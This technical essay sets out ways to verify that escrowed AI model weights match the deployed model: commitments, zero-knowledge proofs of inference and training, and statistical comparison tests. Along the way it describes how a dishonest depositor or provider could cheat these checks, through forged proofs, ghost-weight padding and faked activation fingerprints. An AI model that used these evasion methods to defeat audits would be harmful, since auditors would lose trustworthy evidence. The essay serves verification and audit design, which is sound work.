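Most evidence about the model in service is a hash, such as those reported by model-signing tools or by a chip that attests to the weights it is running. A depositor could therefore compute the plaintext root from its frontier model and the KZG commitment from an older one, then supply a valid proof that the ciphertext contains the older model.

Proving in zero knowledge that both values come from the same file would take a great deal of computation. SHA-256 processes 64 bytes at a time, so the proof would have to cover 15.6 billion steps for a terabyte, and each step takes much longer to prove than to compute. The depositor could instead prove the match for a random sample of shards, but sampling would miss small differences, as it does in spot decryption.

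It is simpler to compute both values in one place. The sealing machine could do so while reading the file, or the attesting chip could compute the KZG commitments along with its hash. At 2 MiB per piece, the commitments for a terabyte take up about 23 megabytes, and a single Merkle root can cover them all. This again means trusting a machine, but only to commit to the file it reads. The machine doesn't need to handle the key or encrypt anything. The agreement could also use the KZG commitments as the model's official identity from the start, which would remove the need to link them to another root.

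A plain KZG commitment, like an unsalted hash, lets outsiders test guesses about a piece. Adding one random number to each piece, as an extra point on the curve, prevents this.

### The secret behind the setup

Someone who knows τ can fake a KZG proof. For any false number y, raising C/g^y to the power 1/(τ − i) gives a proof π that passes the check. A depositor who had kept τ could then seal noise and fake a proof that it was the committed model.

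The usual protection is a ceremony with many participants. Each one takes the published powers, mixes in a secret number and deletes that number. The final τ is the product of all the secrets, so no one can recover it if even one participant deleted theirs. Ethereum's ceremony in 2023 collected more than 140,000 contributions. A beneficiary that takes part in the setup for its own deposit and deletes its number knows that the depositor can't have τ, without having to trust the other participants. For 2 MiB pieces the published powers fill only a few megabytes, so organising a new ceremony would be easy. A state that becomes a beneficiary later would have to trust the earlier participants or ask for a new setup and a new proof.

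The setup's list of powers must also stop at the right power. If it went up to twice the length of the file, the depositor could commit to a more complicated curve that passed through any numbers it chose, including false redundancy. The zk-SNARK may need its own setup, with the same precautions.

### Quantum computers and ciphertext stored for years

All these proofs depend on s being hard to recover from h^s. Shor's algorithm, published in 1994, would recover s on a large enough quantum computer. A thief with such a machine, a copy of the ciphertext and the published vk could open the deposit without any custodian's share. A beneficiary with such a machine and its own copy could open it without waiting for the release condition.

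No existing quantum computer comes close to breaking the 256-bit elliptic curve behind Bitcoin, but the estimated requirements are falling. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could do it in minutes. That is nearly 20 times fewer qubits than earlier estimates. They kept their quantum circuits secret and published a zero-knowledge proof that the circuits exist. Physics World's *new findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* reports that Google's current processor, Willow, has 105 qubits, and that the researchers warn against expecting gradual progress.

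An attacker with a copied deposit has years to break it, compared with about ten minutes to steal from a Bitcoin transaction in progress, so a smaller, slower quantum computer would be enough. Häner, Tripier and colleagues (2026), in *Computing 256-bit elliptic curve discrete logarithms in 26 days*, estimate that 19,397 trapped-ion qubits could break Bitcoin's elliptic curve in 25.7 days, with a 63% chance of success. They work for IonQ, which builds trapped-ion computers, and the machine they describe has not been built. VECK uses a different curve, BLS12-381. Its keys are about as long as Bitcoin's, but the arithmetic involves 381-bit numbers, so an attack would presumably need a somewhat larger machine.

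A quantum computer could also recover τ from the published powers, which Babbush and colleagues call an on-setup attack. The attacker needs the quantum computer only once and can then forge proofs on an ordinary computer. This threatens new deposits more than old ones, because a proof that entered a public log before such machines existed is still good evidence. The secrecy of old deposits is still at risk, because someone who copies the ciphertext and vk today could decrypt the weights once a quantum computer is available.

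The simplest protection for the weights is a second layer of encryption. Once the beneficiary has accepted the proof, the custodians encrypt the whole ciphertext again with AES-256, which Shor's algorithm does not break, and split the new key among themselves. They can fully test the outer layer at any time by removing it and comparing the result with the ciphertext root, because the result is still encrypted. However, the custodians could lose the new key, and the second layer does not protect copies that someone made earlier. The depositor should therefore insist that the beneficiary check the proof at the vault and leave without a copy of the inner ciphertext.

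Parts of the scheme can already use stronger cryptography. Takahashi and Zaverucha encrypted their AES key under Kyber, a method designed to resist quantum computers. They also found that a general scheme for verifiable encryption, which Camenisch and Damgård published in 2000, is unsafe with Kyber and similar methods because these very occasionally decrypt a message wrongly. A cheating prover can get the verifier to accept a ciphertext that decrypts to random data. Takahashi and Zaverucha provide a fix.

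Protecting the key shares with Kyber does not help while vk is public, because a quantum computer could compute the key from vk alone. A fully quantum-resistant scheme would need a different proof for the bulk of the weights, probably one that uses only hashes, and nobody has shown one that is fast enough for a terabyte. Witnessed sealing and spot decryption already work with only hashes and AES. A depositor who expects its weights to stay sensitive for decades might reasonably refuse to publish vk and offer those weaker checks instead.

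## Proving in zero knowledge what the sealed model computes

The proofs in the previous section would also succeed if the deposit were a terabyte of noise. Unlike noise, a real model gives sensible answers, and the depositor can prove that the committed weights do so without opening the deposit or having the custodians release the key. The depositor runs its own copy of the weights on a question from the beneficiary, then returns the answer with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights produced it.

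### What a proof of one answer establishes

Engineers call the running of a trained model inference. For a proof of inference, the depositor publishes the commitment C and the model's architecture, which is everything about the calculation except the weights, such as the number and size of the layers. If F is that calculation, x the question and y the answer, the proof establishes that:

some weights W open C, and F(W, x) = y

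If the proof about the ciphertext uses the same C, the answer came from the escrowed model. Random weights would produce gibberish, so one sensible answer to a question the depositor couldn't have foreseen is strong evidence that the deposit is some kind of language model, though it doesn't show how good the model is or where it came from.

Most of these systems also require the depositor to reveal the architecture.

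### Replacing the model with an integer version

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which repeat one kind of layer dozens of times. Each layer has an attention step, in which each token (a word or piece of a word) uses information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. Most of the computation in both steps is multiplying tables of intermediate results, called activations, by tables of weights.

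Proof systems work with whole numbers modulo a large prime, while models use floating-point numbers, which chips round after every operation, and the order of operations can vary. The depositor therefore has to prove claims about an integer version of the model with fixed rounding rules. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes an integer version of the open Qwen models that multiplies 8-bit numbers and keeps most other activations to 24 bits.

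Arithmetic modulo a prime wraps around like a clock. Modulo 101, 120 and 19 count as the same number, so a cheater could pass off 19 as the sum of 60 and 60. Solberg's prime is about 2.1 billion, and he proves that no intermediate result can reach it. For example, the sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers is at most about 540 million.

The integer version performs slightly worse than the original. For Qwen2.5-32B, it predicted the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity was 8.3% higher. The integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and within 1.7 points on a test of school mathematics.

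A proof about the integer version establishes nothing about a floating-point file in the escrow vault. The simplest remedy is to seal both. The beneficiary would then have an integer model with proven answers and an original that is probably a little better. After release, the beneficiary could run Solberg's conversion program on the original and check that the result matches the sealed integer model, because the program always gives the same output for the same input.

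### Checking a product with hidden weights

Suppose a layer multiplies activations X by weights W to get Z. Checking every entry of Z would take as much work as the multiplication, and the verifier doesn't have W. Instead, it picks random multipliers and adds up all the entries of Z, each times its multipliers. This gives one number, which should equal a sum of products:

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

Each a is a random mixture of numbers from X, and each b is a mixture of weights. If any entry of Z is wrong, the two sides almost certainly differ.

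The prover then uses a method called sum-check, which dates from around 1990, to reduce the long sum to a single product. Take a sum with only two terms, where a is (2, 5) and b is (3, 4), so the total is 6 + 20 = 26. It goes like this:

1. Draw a line through each pair of numbers. The first is 2 + 3t, which gives 2 at t = 0 and 5 at t = 1. The second is 3 + t.
2. The prover sends the product of the lines, g(t) = 6 + 11t + 3t².
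3. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 6 + 20 = 26.
4. The verifier picks a random t, say 10, and works out that g(10) = 416.
5. It obtains the heights of the two lines at 10, which are 32 and 13, and checks that 32 × 13 = 416.

A cheater who claimed a total of 27 would have to send a different quadratic to pass step 3. Two different quadratics agree at at most two values of t, and Solberg's verifier picks from about 2^124 values, so the cheater would almost certainly fail step 5. For longer sums, each round halves the number of terms, so 4,096 terms take 12 rounds.

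The prover gives the height of the weight line by opening the commitment at a random point, much like the KZG openings in the previous section. The height of the activation line becomes a claim about the model's preceding step, which the prover proves in the same way, working backwards from the model's output to its input.

Each opened height reveals a little about the weights. A zero-knowledge system hides these values with random masks, but *Sable* doesn't yet. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 *Sable* proofs would reveal all the weights, so he recommends *Sable* only for models whose weights are already public.

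### Softmax, normalisation and rounding

Some parts of a layer are not additions or multiplications. Attention uses softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive shares that add up to one:

share_i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + …)

Proof systems usually handle the exponential with a public table of inputs and outputs. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses tables of 65,536 rows. The prover looks up each exponential and proves that the input and output form a row of the table. For the division, the prover supplies the quotient and proves that multiplying it by the divisor gives the original number. Normalisation, which keeps activations at a steady scale, requires dividing by the square root of an average of squares. The squares are ordinary arithmetic, and the reciprocal square root comes from another table. These tables changed the perplexity of Wang's test models by less than 0.0001.

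Proving billions of lookups one at a time would take far too long, so many systems, including Solberg's, combine them in one equation. The prover merges each looked-up pair into a single number a_i and each row of the table into a number t_j, then counts how often it used each row, m_j. For a random z, the following should hold:

Σ 1/(z − a_i) = Σ m_j/(z − t_j)

A pair that isn't in the table adds a term on the left that nothing on the right can match. But the counts also wrap around at the prime, so a false pair used exactly that many times would vanish from the equation. A 16,384-token proof for Qwen2.5-32B needs about 700 billion lookups, far more than the prime, so Solberg splits them into batches too small for this to happen.

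Rounding uses lookups too. To divide 1,000 by 64 and round down, the prover supplies a quotient of 15 and a remainder of 40, and shows that 64 × 15 + 40 = 1,000. It must also use a lookup to show that the remainder lies between 0 and 63. Otherwise it could claim a quotient of 14 with a remainder of 104.

The prover can also prove each layer separately. In NanoZK, every layer's proof includes commitments to the layer's input and output, and the verifier checks that each output commitment matches the next layer's input commitment. Different machines can then prove different layers in parallel. In nearly all these systems, the prover derives the verifier's random choices by hashing its earlier messages, so the proof is a file that anyone can check later.

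### From single answers to a test score

Proving a model's answers across a whole test set can establish its accuracy, whereas one proven answer shows very little about quality. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes how to do this. A developer commits to its weights, proves the model's output on every test item, and combines the proofs into a certificate that the committed model achieved a certain accuracy. Users can later demand a proof that a particular answer came from the same weights. The models tested were far smaller than today's language models, but the method doesn't depend on size.

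An escrow exam needs stricter rules, because the depositor is both the candidate and the person running the test:

1. The depositor publishes the commitment.
2. Only then does the beneficiary choose the questions, either by writing new ones or by drawing them at random from a large pool.
3. The depositor returns an answer and a proof for every question. A missing answer counts as wrong.
4. The beneficiary checks the proofs and marks the answers.

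If the depositor saw the questions before committing, it could train a small model on the answers and seal that instead. Because models usually pick each token partly at random, the depositor could also rerun a question until the answer was right and prove only that run. To prevent this, the exam should either require the most likely token every time (greedy decoding) or use a random seed that the beneficiary supplies. *Sable* can prove that an answer followed from such a seed and that the model stopped where its rules required.

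If the answers are sensitive, for example because the exam covers cyberattacks, the depositor could keep them hidden and prove only how many were right. This would require a more complicated proof.

A test of a thousand questions measures accuracy fairly coarsely. If a model gets 80% right, the 95% margin of error is about 2.5 points either way. That is precise enough to expose a model from two generations ago, but might miss a slightly weaker version of the current one.

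### The fastest proofs in late 2026

The usual baseline is zkLLM, a 2024 system. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reports that zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to prove one inference by Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. The proof was 183 kilobytes and took 2.36 seconds to check.

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports results for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion per token. On one H100 chip, FlashProve processes about 110 tokens per second, or a 1,024-token request in just over nine seconds. The proof is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check on an ordinary 24-thread processor. Committing to the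 weights takes 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests, far more than an escrow would need.

FlashProve is much faster than an earlier system, VerInf, which needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens on the same model, according to Anthropic's report as cited in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve still takes 72 to 94 times as much chip time as processing the text without a proof. Attestable, a company, claims a speed of 53 to 77 tokens per second on a different model but has not published its code.

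FlashProve hides the weights, as an escrow requires, but it handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time and, by default, proves only the single token that follows the text. This default suits multiple-choice questions but rules out the long reasoning that today's best models rely on. An optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser standard than greedy decoding, and Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports no measurable loss of speed. Infobae adds that an observer who timed each proof might learn something about the weights. A depositor could prevent this by releasing all its proofs together at a fixed time.

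The integer problem also arises here. Ticong notes that Anthropic's team scored 192 replies from the ordinary floating-point model, and none matched the integer model's top choice at every position. A depositor therefore has to run the integer version from the start, because it can't later prove answers that its public service gave using the floating-point model.

A beneficiary might reasonably hesitate to rely on a verifier written by a potential depositor. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol is sound, and wrote a slow reference verifier in it. Help Net Security reports that this verifier gave the same result as the fast one on every test proof. Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, so a beneficiary would want its own experts to read the Lean statements. It should also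 use the slow verifier for a one-time exam.

*Sable* appeared the same month and handles longer texts. On one RTX PRO 6000 chip, it proves Qwen2.5-32B's computation over 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds and over 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds. Its proofs for the longer texts are hundreds of megabytes in size. One processor core checks the 4,096-token proof in 19 seconds.

Other recent results are harder to apply to frontier models. Wang measured complete NanoZK layers only up to a width of 128 activations per token, at which each layer took 94 seconds on one processor. For GPT-2, a small model from 2019 with a width of 768, Wang projects about 68 seconds per layer, assuming a GPU. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 104 seconds for the smallest GPT-2 and 526 seconds for a larger one, both with only 16 tokens of text on 32 processor threads. Longer texts added much more work than more precise weights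 did, so a depositor would gain little by compressing the weights for the exam.

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents ZK-DeepSeek, named after the DeepSeek models, the largest of which have 671 billion parameters. Its main contribution is a more efficient way to prove matrix products. Multiplying 1,000 rows of 10,000 activations by a 10,000-by-10,000 table of weights takes 100 billion multiplications, but the proof needs a number of constraints (equations it has to satisfy) proportional to about 110 million. The part of the proof that concerns the weights can be reused for the next question, which would help with a long exam. The proofs stay the same size however deep the model is, but a small proof can still take a very long time to produce, so constant size is no evidence that anyone can prove a 671-billion-parameter model's answers at a useful speed.

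### Proving only a sample of the calculation

Several systems save work by checking random parts of the calculation. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) uses sampling to avoid the integer version. The prover runs the model as usual in floating point and commits to a record of its intermediate results. For each randomly chosen piece of the calculation, the proof shows that the output is within the rounding error the hardware could have caused. Errors can't build up across pieces because each piece starts from the recorded inputs.

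The arithmetic is the same as for spot decryption. If at least half of the calculation is wrong, the chance that 105 random checks all miss the errors is at most (1/2)^105. A cheater who made 2^64 attempts would still have less than one chance in 2^40 of succeeding. Song applies 105 checks to each of three parts of the work, for 315 in all.

With the default settings, however, almost half of the calculation or almost half of the tokens in a reply can be wrong without detection. Lowering the limit to 10% takes 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times the work. Song chose these defaults to catch providers who save money by serving a cheaper model, which spoils most of the calculation. An escrow depositor has a different motive and doesn't mind running an inferior model in full if it can then change the answer to "B", which takes one token. Song explicitly excludes small changes to the output from the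 guarantee.

The measurements are also at an early stage. Using 153 checks and a random seed from outside, FlashProve-Next took 450 seconds to prove a reply by Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters. The proof that this fast version hides the weights is unfinished.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) checks randomly chosen layers of models up to Llama-2-70B, although its result for that model comes from a single run. According to Song, its prototype does not hide the weights. Sampling layers has the same weakness against a depositor that wants to fake an answer. Llama-2-70B has 80 layers, and the depositor could produce any reply by falsifying only the output of the last one. A check of ten random layers would miss this seven times in eight.

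*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* goes furthest in reducing computation. The prover commits to a record of the full calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, then opens the values along a path through the network. Each opening takes a few thousandths of a millisecond, and checking the result takes about 12 milliseconds. But the roughly 3.4-megabyte proof contains some of the weights, so a long exam would gradually reveal the model. The guarantee also relies on the observation that different models produce measurably different records, rather than on a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard, so a depositor with a large budget could look for an exception.

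| System | Model | Hardware | Time to prove | Proof size | Hides weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | GPU | 388 s | 183 KB | Yes |
| NanoZK | one layer, width 128 | one CPU | 94 s | 5.7 KB | Yes |
| *Sable* | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | one RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 135 MiB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 1,024 tokens | one H100 | about 9 s | 19 MB | Yes |
| FlashProve-Next (sampled) | Qwen3-0.6B | one RTX 6000D | 450 s | 8 MiB | Not yet proven |

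Only the full proofs are good enough for an exam that a hostile depositor might want to fake. Where cost matters more, the main alternative is hardware attestation, which *AViD Workshop 2026* describes as evidence that nobody has tampered with the code running on a chip.

### What 1,000 questions would cost

Nobody has published a full proof for a trillion-parameter model, so the figures here are extrapolated from the measured speeds, assuming that proving time grows in proportion to the number of parameters used for each token.

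At FlashProve's speed, 1,000 questions of 1,024 tokens each would take 2.6 hours on one H100 for Llama 4 Maverick. A trillion-parameter model would take about 7.6 hours if it used 50 billion parameters per token, or a little over six days if it used all of them. At $3 per chip-hour, the two trillion-parameter cases would cost about $23 and $460, respectively.

Long reasoning takes longer to prove. At *Sable*'s speed for 16,384 tokens, the same two models would need about seven days and 144 days on one chip. A hundred chips could finish the larger job in a day and a half, for about $10,000. Adding zero knowledge would increase the time and cost, as would a mixture-of-experts design, which *Sable* proves much less efficiently per active parameter than FlashProve does.

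The beneficiary would also have to check the proofs. A thousand FlashProve proofs fill about 19 gigabytes, and checking them one after another would take nearly five hours on a single computer.

Even if these estimates are ten times too low, the exam would cost very little compared with the model. The main obstacles are that the software for long, private proofs doesn't exist yet and that the depositor would have to build and test an integer version of its model.

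### A large model that does the work of a small one

A valid proof shows that the weights satisfy the model's equations, but they may do so trivially. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows how a provider could advertise a large model and commit to weights of the right size, yet do only as much computation as a small model requires.

They make a model look deeper by exploiting the way a transformer layer adds its results to its input:

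output = input + (new material × W_out)

If W_out is all zeros, the layer passes its input through unchanged. A provider could add 40 such layers to a 40-layer model and truthfully prove that its answers came from an 80-layer architecture. To make a model look wider, the provider can build larger tables from copies of the small model's tables, with zeros in between. Doubling the width quadruples the size of each table, but three-quarters of the numbers are zeros or repeats. The padded model gives exactly the same answers as the small one. Gong and colleagues call the added numbers ghost weights and stress that the proof system is working correctly. Users are mistaken if they treat a proof about a large architecture as evidence of a large model.

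Gong and colleagues consider a provider that wants to save on computing. In an escrow, the depositor might instead withhold its best model and deposit an older one, padded with ghost weights to make up the size. Spot decryption would not detect this, because the ghost weights are part of the committed file.

The remedies they mention lie mostly outside the proof. They call for protections that tie a correct answer to a verifiable amount of work, and say that testing the model's behaviour, comparing it with a reference model, or monitoring the provider's machines might reveal a large exaggeration. The attack needs private weights with no outside reference, so it fails if the commitment is already tied to a known model. For an escrow, the obvious reference is the deployed model.

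Looking at the weights might also help, although this is an inference. Inspectors who opened a few hundred random shards would notice that half the numbers in each table were zero. A depositor could probably hide the zeros by rotating the activations and undoing the rotation in the next table, which would replace the zeros with ordinary-looking numbers without changing the model's answers. The depositor could instead prove facts about whole tables in zero knowledge, for example that none consists of repeated parts, but someone would have to anticipate every trick.

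Exam proofs avoid part of the problem. If the committed weights answer 85% of new questions correctly, a beneficiary that cares about results has lost nothing on those questions, even if half the layers are hollow. It could remove the hollow layers after release and run the model with less compute. The remaining risk is that the model does poorly on tasks the exam didn't cover. A small model trained heavily on multiple-choice science might match a frontier model on such exams but fail at a week-long programming task. The exam therefore has to resemble the work the beneficiary expects to need, and much of that work is far longer than 1,024 tokens.

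### Proving how the weights were trained

A more ambitious proof would cover the training itself. Training changes the weights in small steps. In its simplest form, each step is:

W_next = W − η · (average gradient on a batch of data)

The gradient measures how the error changes with each weight, and η sets the size of the step. A proof of training shows that the depositor started from certain weights, applied this rule to committed data for the declared number of steps, and ended with the committed model. The prover can fold each step's proof into the next, so the final proof stays short.

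*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system for proving in zero knowledge that a model was trained correctly. Kaizen took 15 minutes to prove each training step for an image model with 10 million parameters and batches of 16 images. The proof was 1.63 megabytes, and a verifier could check it in 130 milliseconds however many steps it covered.

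Training a frontier model takes far more computation. For a model that uses 17 billion parameters per token and trains on 10 trillion tokens, proving just the forward calculation at FlashProve's speed would take one H100 about 2,900 years. Training takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as the forward calculation, so proving all of it would take about 8,600 chip-years, or about a month on 100,000 chips. The training itself would take about 80 chip-years, so the proof would take about a hundred times as much computation. The estimate also assumes that training uses exact integer arithmetic, which no leading developer is known to use.

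Such a proof would largely rule out hollow weights, because a model that started from random numbers and went through the declared training on real text would be very unlikely to end up with layers that do nothing. The beneficiary would also know how much computation went into the model, which is a rough guide to its quality.

The depositor would have to plan for the proof before training began. It would need to commit to the data and the random starting weights, then either prove each step as it went or keep enough records to reconstruct every step later. Proving only a random sample of steps would take less computation, but a depositor that altered the weights in a single step would probably go undetected.

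Even a complete proof of training would not show that the model is the one the depositor agreed to escrow. A depositor could train a mediocre model, prove every step of the training, and deposit that model while serving a better one to its customers.

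## Comparing the sealed copy with the model in service

The public service is the best evidence of which model the beneficiary is owed, so a beneficiary can check the sealed weights by giving them and the service the same prompts and comparing the answers. The weights have to run in an inspection enclosure, an isolated facility or chip that they cannot leave.

Nobody has published such a comparison for an escrowed model. Most of the statistics come from research into whether companies that rent out open models serve the ones they advertise. Applying these statistics to an escrowed model is an inference.

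### How the comparison would run

1. The depositor logs the plaintext and ciphertext roots and states which product the deposit matches, and on what date.
2. The beneficiary writes prompts in secret and sends them to the public service through ordinary customer accounts.
3. It gives a custodian a hash of the prompts and answers, so that it cannot alter them later.
4. The custodians bring the ciphertext and their key shares to the enclosure, where a machine decrypts the model and checks every shard against the plaintext root.
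5. The sealed model answers the same prompts, and a program in the enclosure compares the two sets of answers. Only the result leaves.
6. Both sides watch the destruction of every drive that held the weights.

The service has to answer the prompts before the sealed model does. Otherwise, a depositor with a hidden transmitter in the enclosure could learn the prompts and prepare the service for them. The sealed model's answers stay inside the enclosure to protect the depositor, since a rigged machine could hide pieces of the weights in those answers. Step 4 is also a stronger check than spot decryption because it covers the whole file.

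### Why identical weights can give different answers

A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The software around it converts the scores into probabilities and usually picks a token at random according to them. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one different pick can change the rest of the answer.

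Greedy decoding (a temperature of zero) removes random sampling, but answers can still differ because of rounding. The bfloat16 format keeps only two or three significant digits. Adding 1 to 256 gives 256, because the next number the format can store is 258. So (256 + 1) + 1 comes to 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) comes to 258. Chips often use more digits for their running totals, but the order of addition still affects the last digits. That order varies with the type of chip, the software and the batch of requests that the chip handles together. In mixture-of-experts models, other requests in the batch can also affect which experts process a token.

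Most of these differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two tokens have nearly equal scores. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which Qwen3-235B gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs at a temperature of zero. A single mismatch between the sealed model and the service is therefore weak evidence of cheating.

### Comparing two piles of answers

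Suppose the beneficiary has 250 answers from the sealed model and 250 from the service. A two-sample test estimates whether both piles could have come from the same source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token. They then compute a distance:

D = (average similarity within pile 1) + (average within pile 2) − 2 × (average between piles)

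Suppose two answers from the same pile agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, but answers from different piles agree at 9. Then D is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If the models were identical, D would be close to zero. To see how large D can get by chance, the tester can shuffle all the answers together, deal them into two new piles, calculate D again, and repeat this a thousand times. If the real D is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the models differ. This test wrongly finds a difference between identical models one time in 20.

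Gao and colleagues tried the test on five open models, using 25 prompts and ten answers of up to 50 tokens to each. Its median power (the chance of detecting a real change) was 77.4% for changes such as quantisation and watermarking. It worked well for weights rounded to 4 or 8 bits, but was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It also detected light extra training on 1,000 examples more than half the time.

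Public services often return text instead of tokens, so the tester has to compare characters, which lowers the test's power. The test still always detected when a different model had been substituted, except within the Llama family. It distinguished Llama-3.1 8B from the 70B version 75% of the time, and Llama-3 8B from Llama-3.1 8B 76% of the time. This exception matters for escrow because a dishonest depositor would probably seal a close relative of the model it serves. Three independent tests with 75% power would all miss the switch only 1.6% of the time, but an honest depositor would fail at least one of them 14% of the time. Collecting more answers for a single test increases its power without increasing the rate of false accusations.

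The test requires no help from the service. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial versions of four Llama models, at a cost of less than $1 per audit, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. The Llama-3 8B that Perplexity served differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did, which is a different company's model.

Failing to find a difference between two models does not show that they are the same. A test that only looks for differences would pass almost any deposit if it used few answers, so a dishonest depositor would argue for a small sample. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) offers a better starting point. An equivalence test assumes that the two sources differ by at least an agreed margin and passes the deposit only if the data rule that out, so too few answers lead to a failure. The parties could set the margin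 well below the distance between the depositor's current model and its previous one. The beneficiary can measure that distance while the depositor still sells both.

Many models now work as agents that choose tools such as a web search or a code interpreter, so testers can also compare these choices. *AgentProv* (2026) puts an agent in fixed situations with a short list of options and compares how often it picks each one. Because there are few options, enough samples will reveal any difference in the agent's choices, but not in how well it uses the tools.

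### Scoring each token against the sealed model

Two-sample tests treat both models as black boxes, but the tester can read the sealed model's logits inside the enclosure. The tester can feed the sealed model one of the service's answers and see what probability it assigns to each token. This takes one pass over the finished text, which is faster than generating a new answer.

A simple summary is the cross-entropy, the average of −log(p) over all tokens the service returned, where p is the probability the sealed model gives to each token. If another model wrote the answers, this average will usually differ from the average for the sealed model's own answers. A cheat can hide the difference by adjusting the temperature. When Karvonen and colleagues did this with quantised versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the cross-entropy test did little better than guessing.

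Karvonen and colleagues propose a stricter method, Token-DiFR, that removes most of the randomness. Random picks on a computer come from a seed, a starting number that determines all the later ones. Many services pick tokens by adding random noise g to each logit ℓ, multiplied by the temperature T, and taking the highest total. A tester who knows the seed can recreate the noise and measure how far the returned token falls short of the best one:

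δ = (ℓ_best + T·g_best) − (ℓ_returned + T·g_returned)

For example, suppose "large" has a logit of 5.0 and noise of −0.3, "big" has a logit of 4.8 and noise of +0.4, and T is 1. The totals are 4.7 and 5.2, so the service should return "big", and δ is zero if it does. If it returns "large", δ is 5.2 − 4.7 = 0.5. With honest services, over 98% of tokens matched exactly, and most of the rest were near-ties.

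The team tested the method on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. They report accuracy as AUC, the chance that answers from an altered model score as more suspicious than answers from an unaltered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. For weights rounded to 4 bits, the AUC passed 0.999 within 300 tokens, about a page of text. Detecting 8-bit rounding took a few thousand tokens. The hardest case was a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, where the AUC was only 0.77 after 10,000 tokens when the two sides used different chips. With matching chips and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change, so the enclosure should match the service's hardware and software as closely as possible.

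The service has to let customers set the seed, and the tester has to know exactly how the service picks tokens. Neither is necessary at a temperature of zero, where there is no sampling noise. Karvonen and colleagues used a temperature of zero in November 2025 to check five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B, collecting about 500,000 tokens from each. One company's answers were consistent with nearly unmodified weights, and another's with the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three differed more, but two of them used an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explained much of the gap.

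A hostile depositor could use the sealed model only for requests at temperature zero and its best model for everything else, and few customers would notice. Cross-entropy works at ordinary temperatures without a seed, but it needs five to ten times as many tokens to detect changes such as quantisation. Many services also hide their models' reasoning and show only the final answer. The sealed model cannot score the answer properly without that reasoning, so the depositor would have to supply it to the enclosure.

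### Fingerprinting the model's internal values

Tokens carry little information about the calculation that produced them, since two slightly different models will usually pick the same one. The two models' internal activations differ every time. In *TOPLOC* (2025), Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues have the service save the 128 largest activations in the last layer every 32 tokens, because rounding affects large values least. The service packs them into a 258-byte fingerprint. A tester with the weights recomputes the activations and counts how many of the 128 differ in rough size.

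Honest repeats on different chips and software gave at most 28 mismatches, while other models gave at least 125 and hidden changes to the prompt gave at least 67. A limit of 38 produced no false alarms and no misses. However, the margin between 8-bit and 16-bit calculations was thin, and the team expects slight extra training to be hard to detect.

Karvonen and colleagues' own version, Activation-DiFR, compresses the activations with a random projection instead of keeping only the largest ones. It detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens. Detecting 8-bit rounding of the KV cache (the stored results for earlier tokens) took about 16 to 20 tokens for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The fingerprints were 25% to 75% smaller than TOPLOC's for the same accuracy.

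Both methods require the depositor to record the fingerprints, so a dishonest depositor could cheat. A matching fingerprint shows that the model produces the recorded activations when it processes the text, but not that it generated the text. A depositor could answer customers with its best model, run the finished answers through the sealed model, and record the activations from that run, and every fingerprint would match. The tester therefore also has to check how the service picked the tokens, using Token-DiFR or a similar method.

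### Repeating the calculation exactly

A tester with the same type of chip could simply repeat a request and look for any difference, but only if the depositor adopted deterministic inference for the public service.

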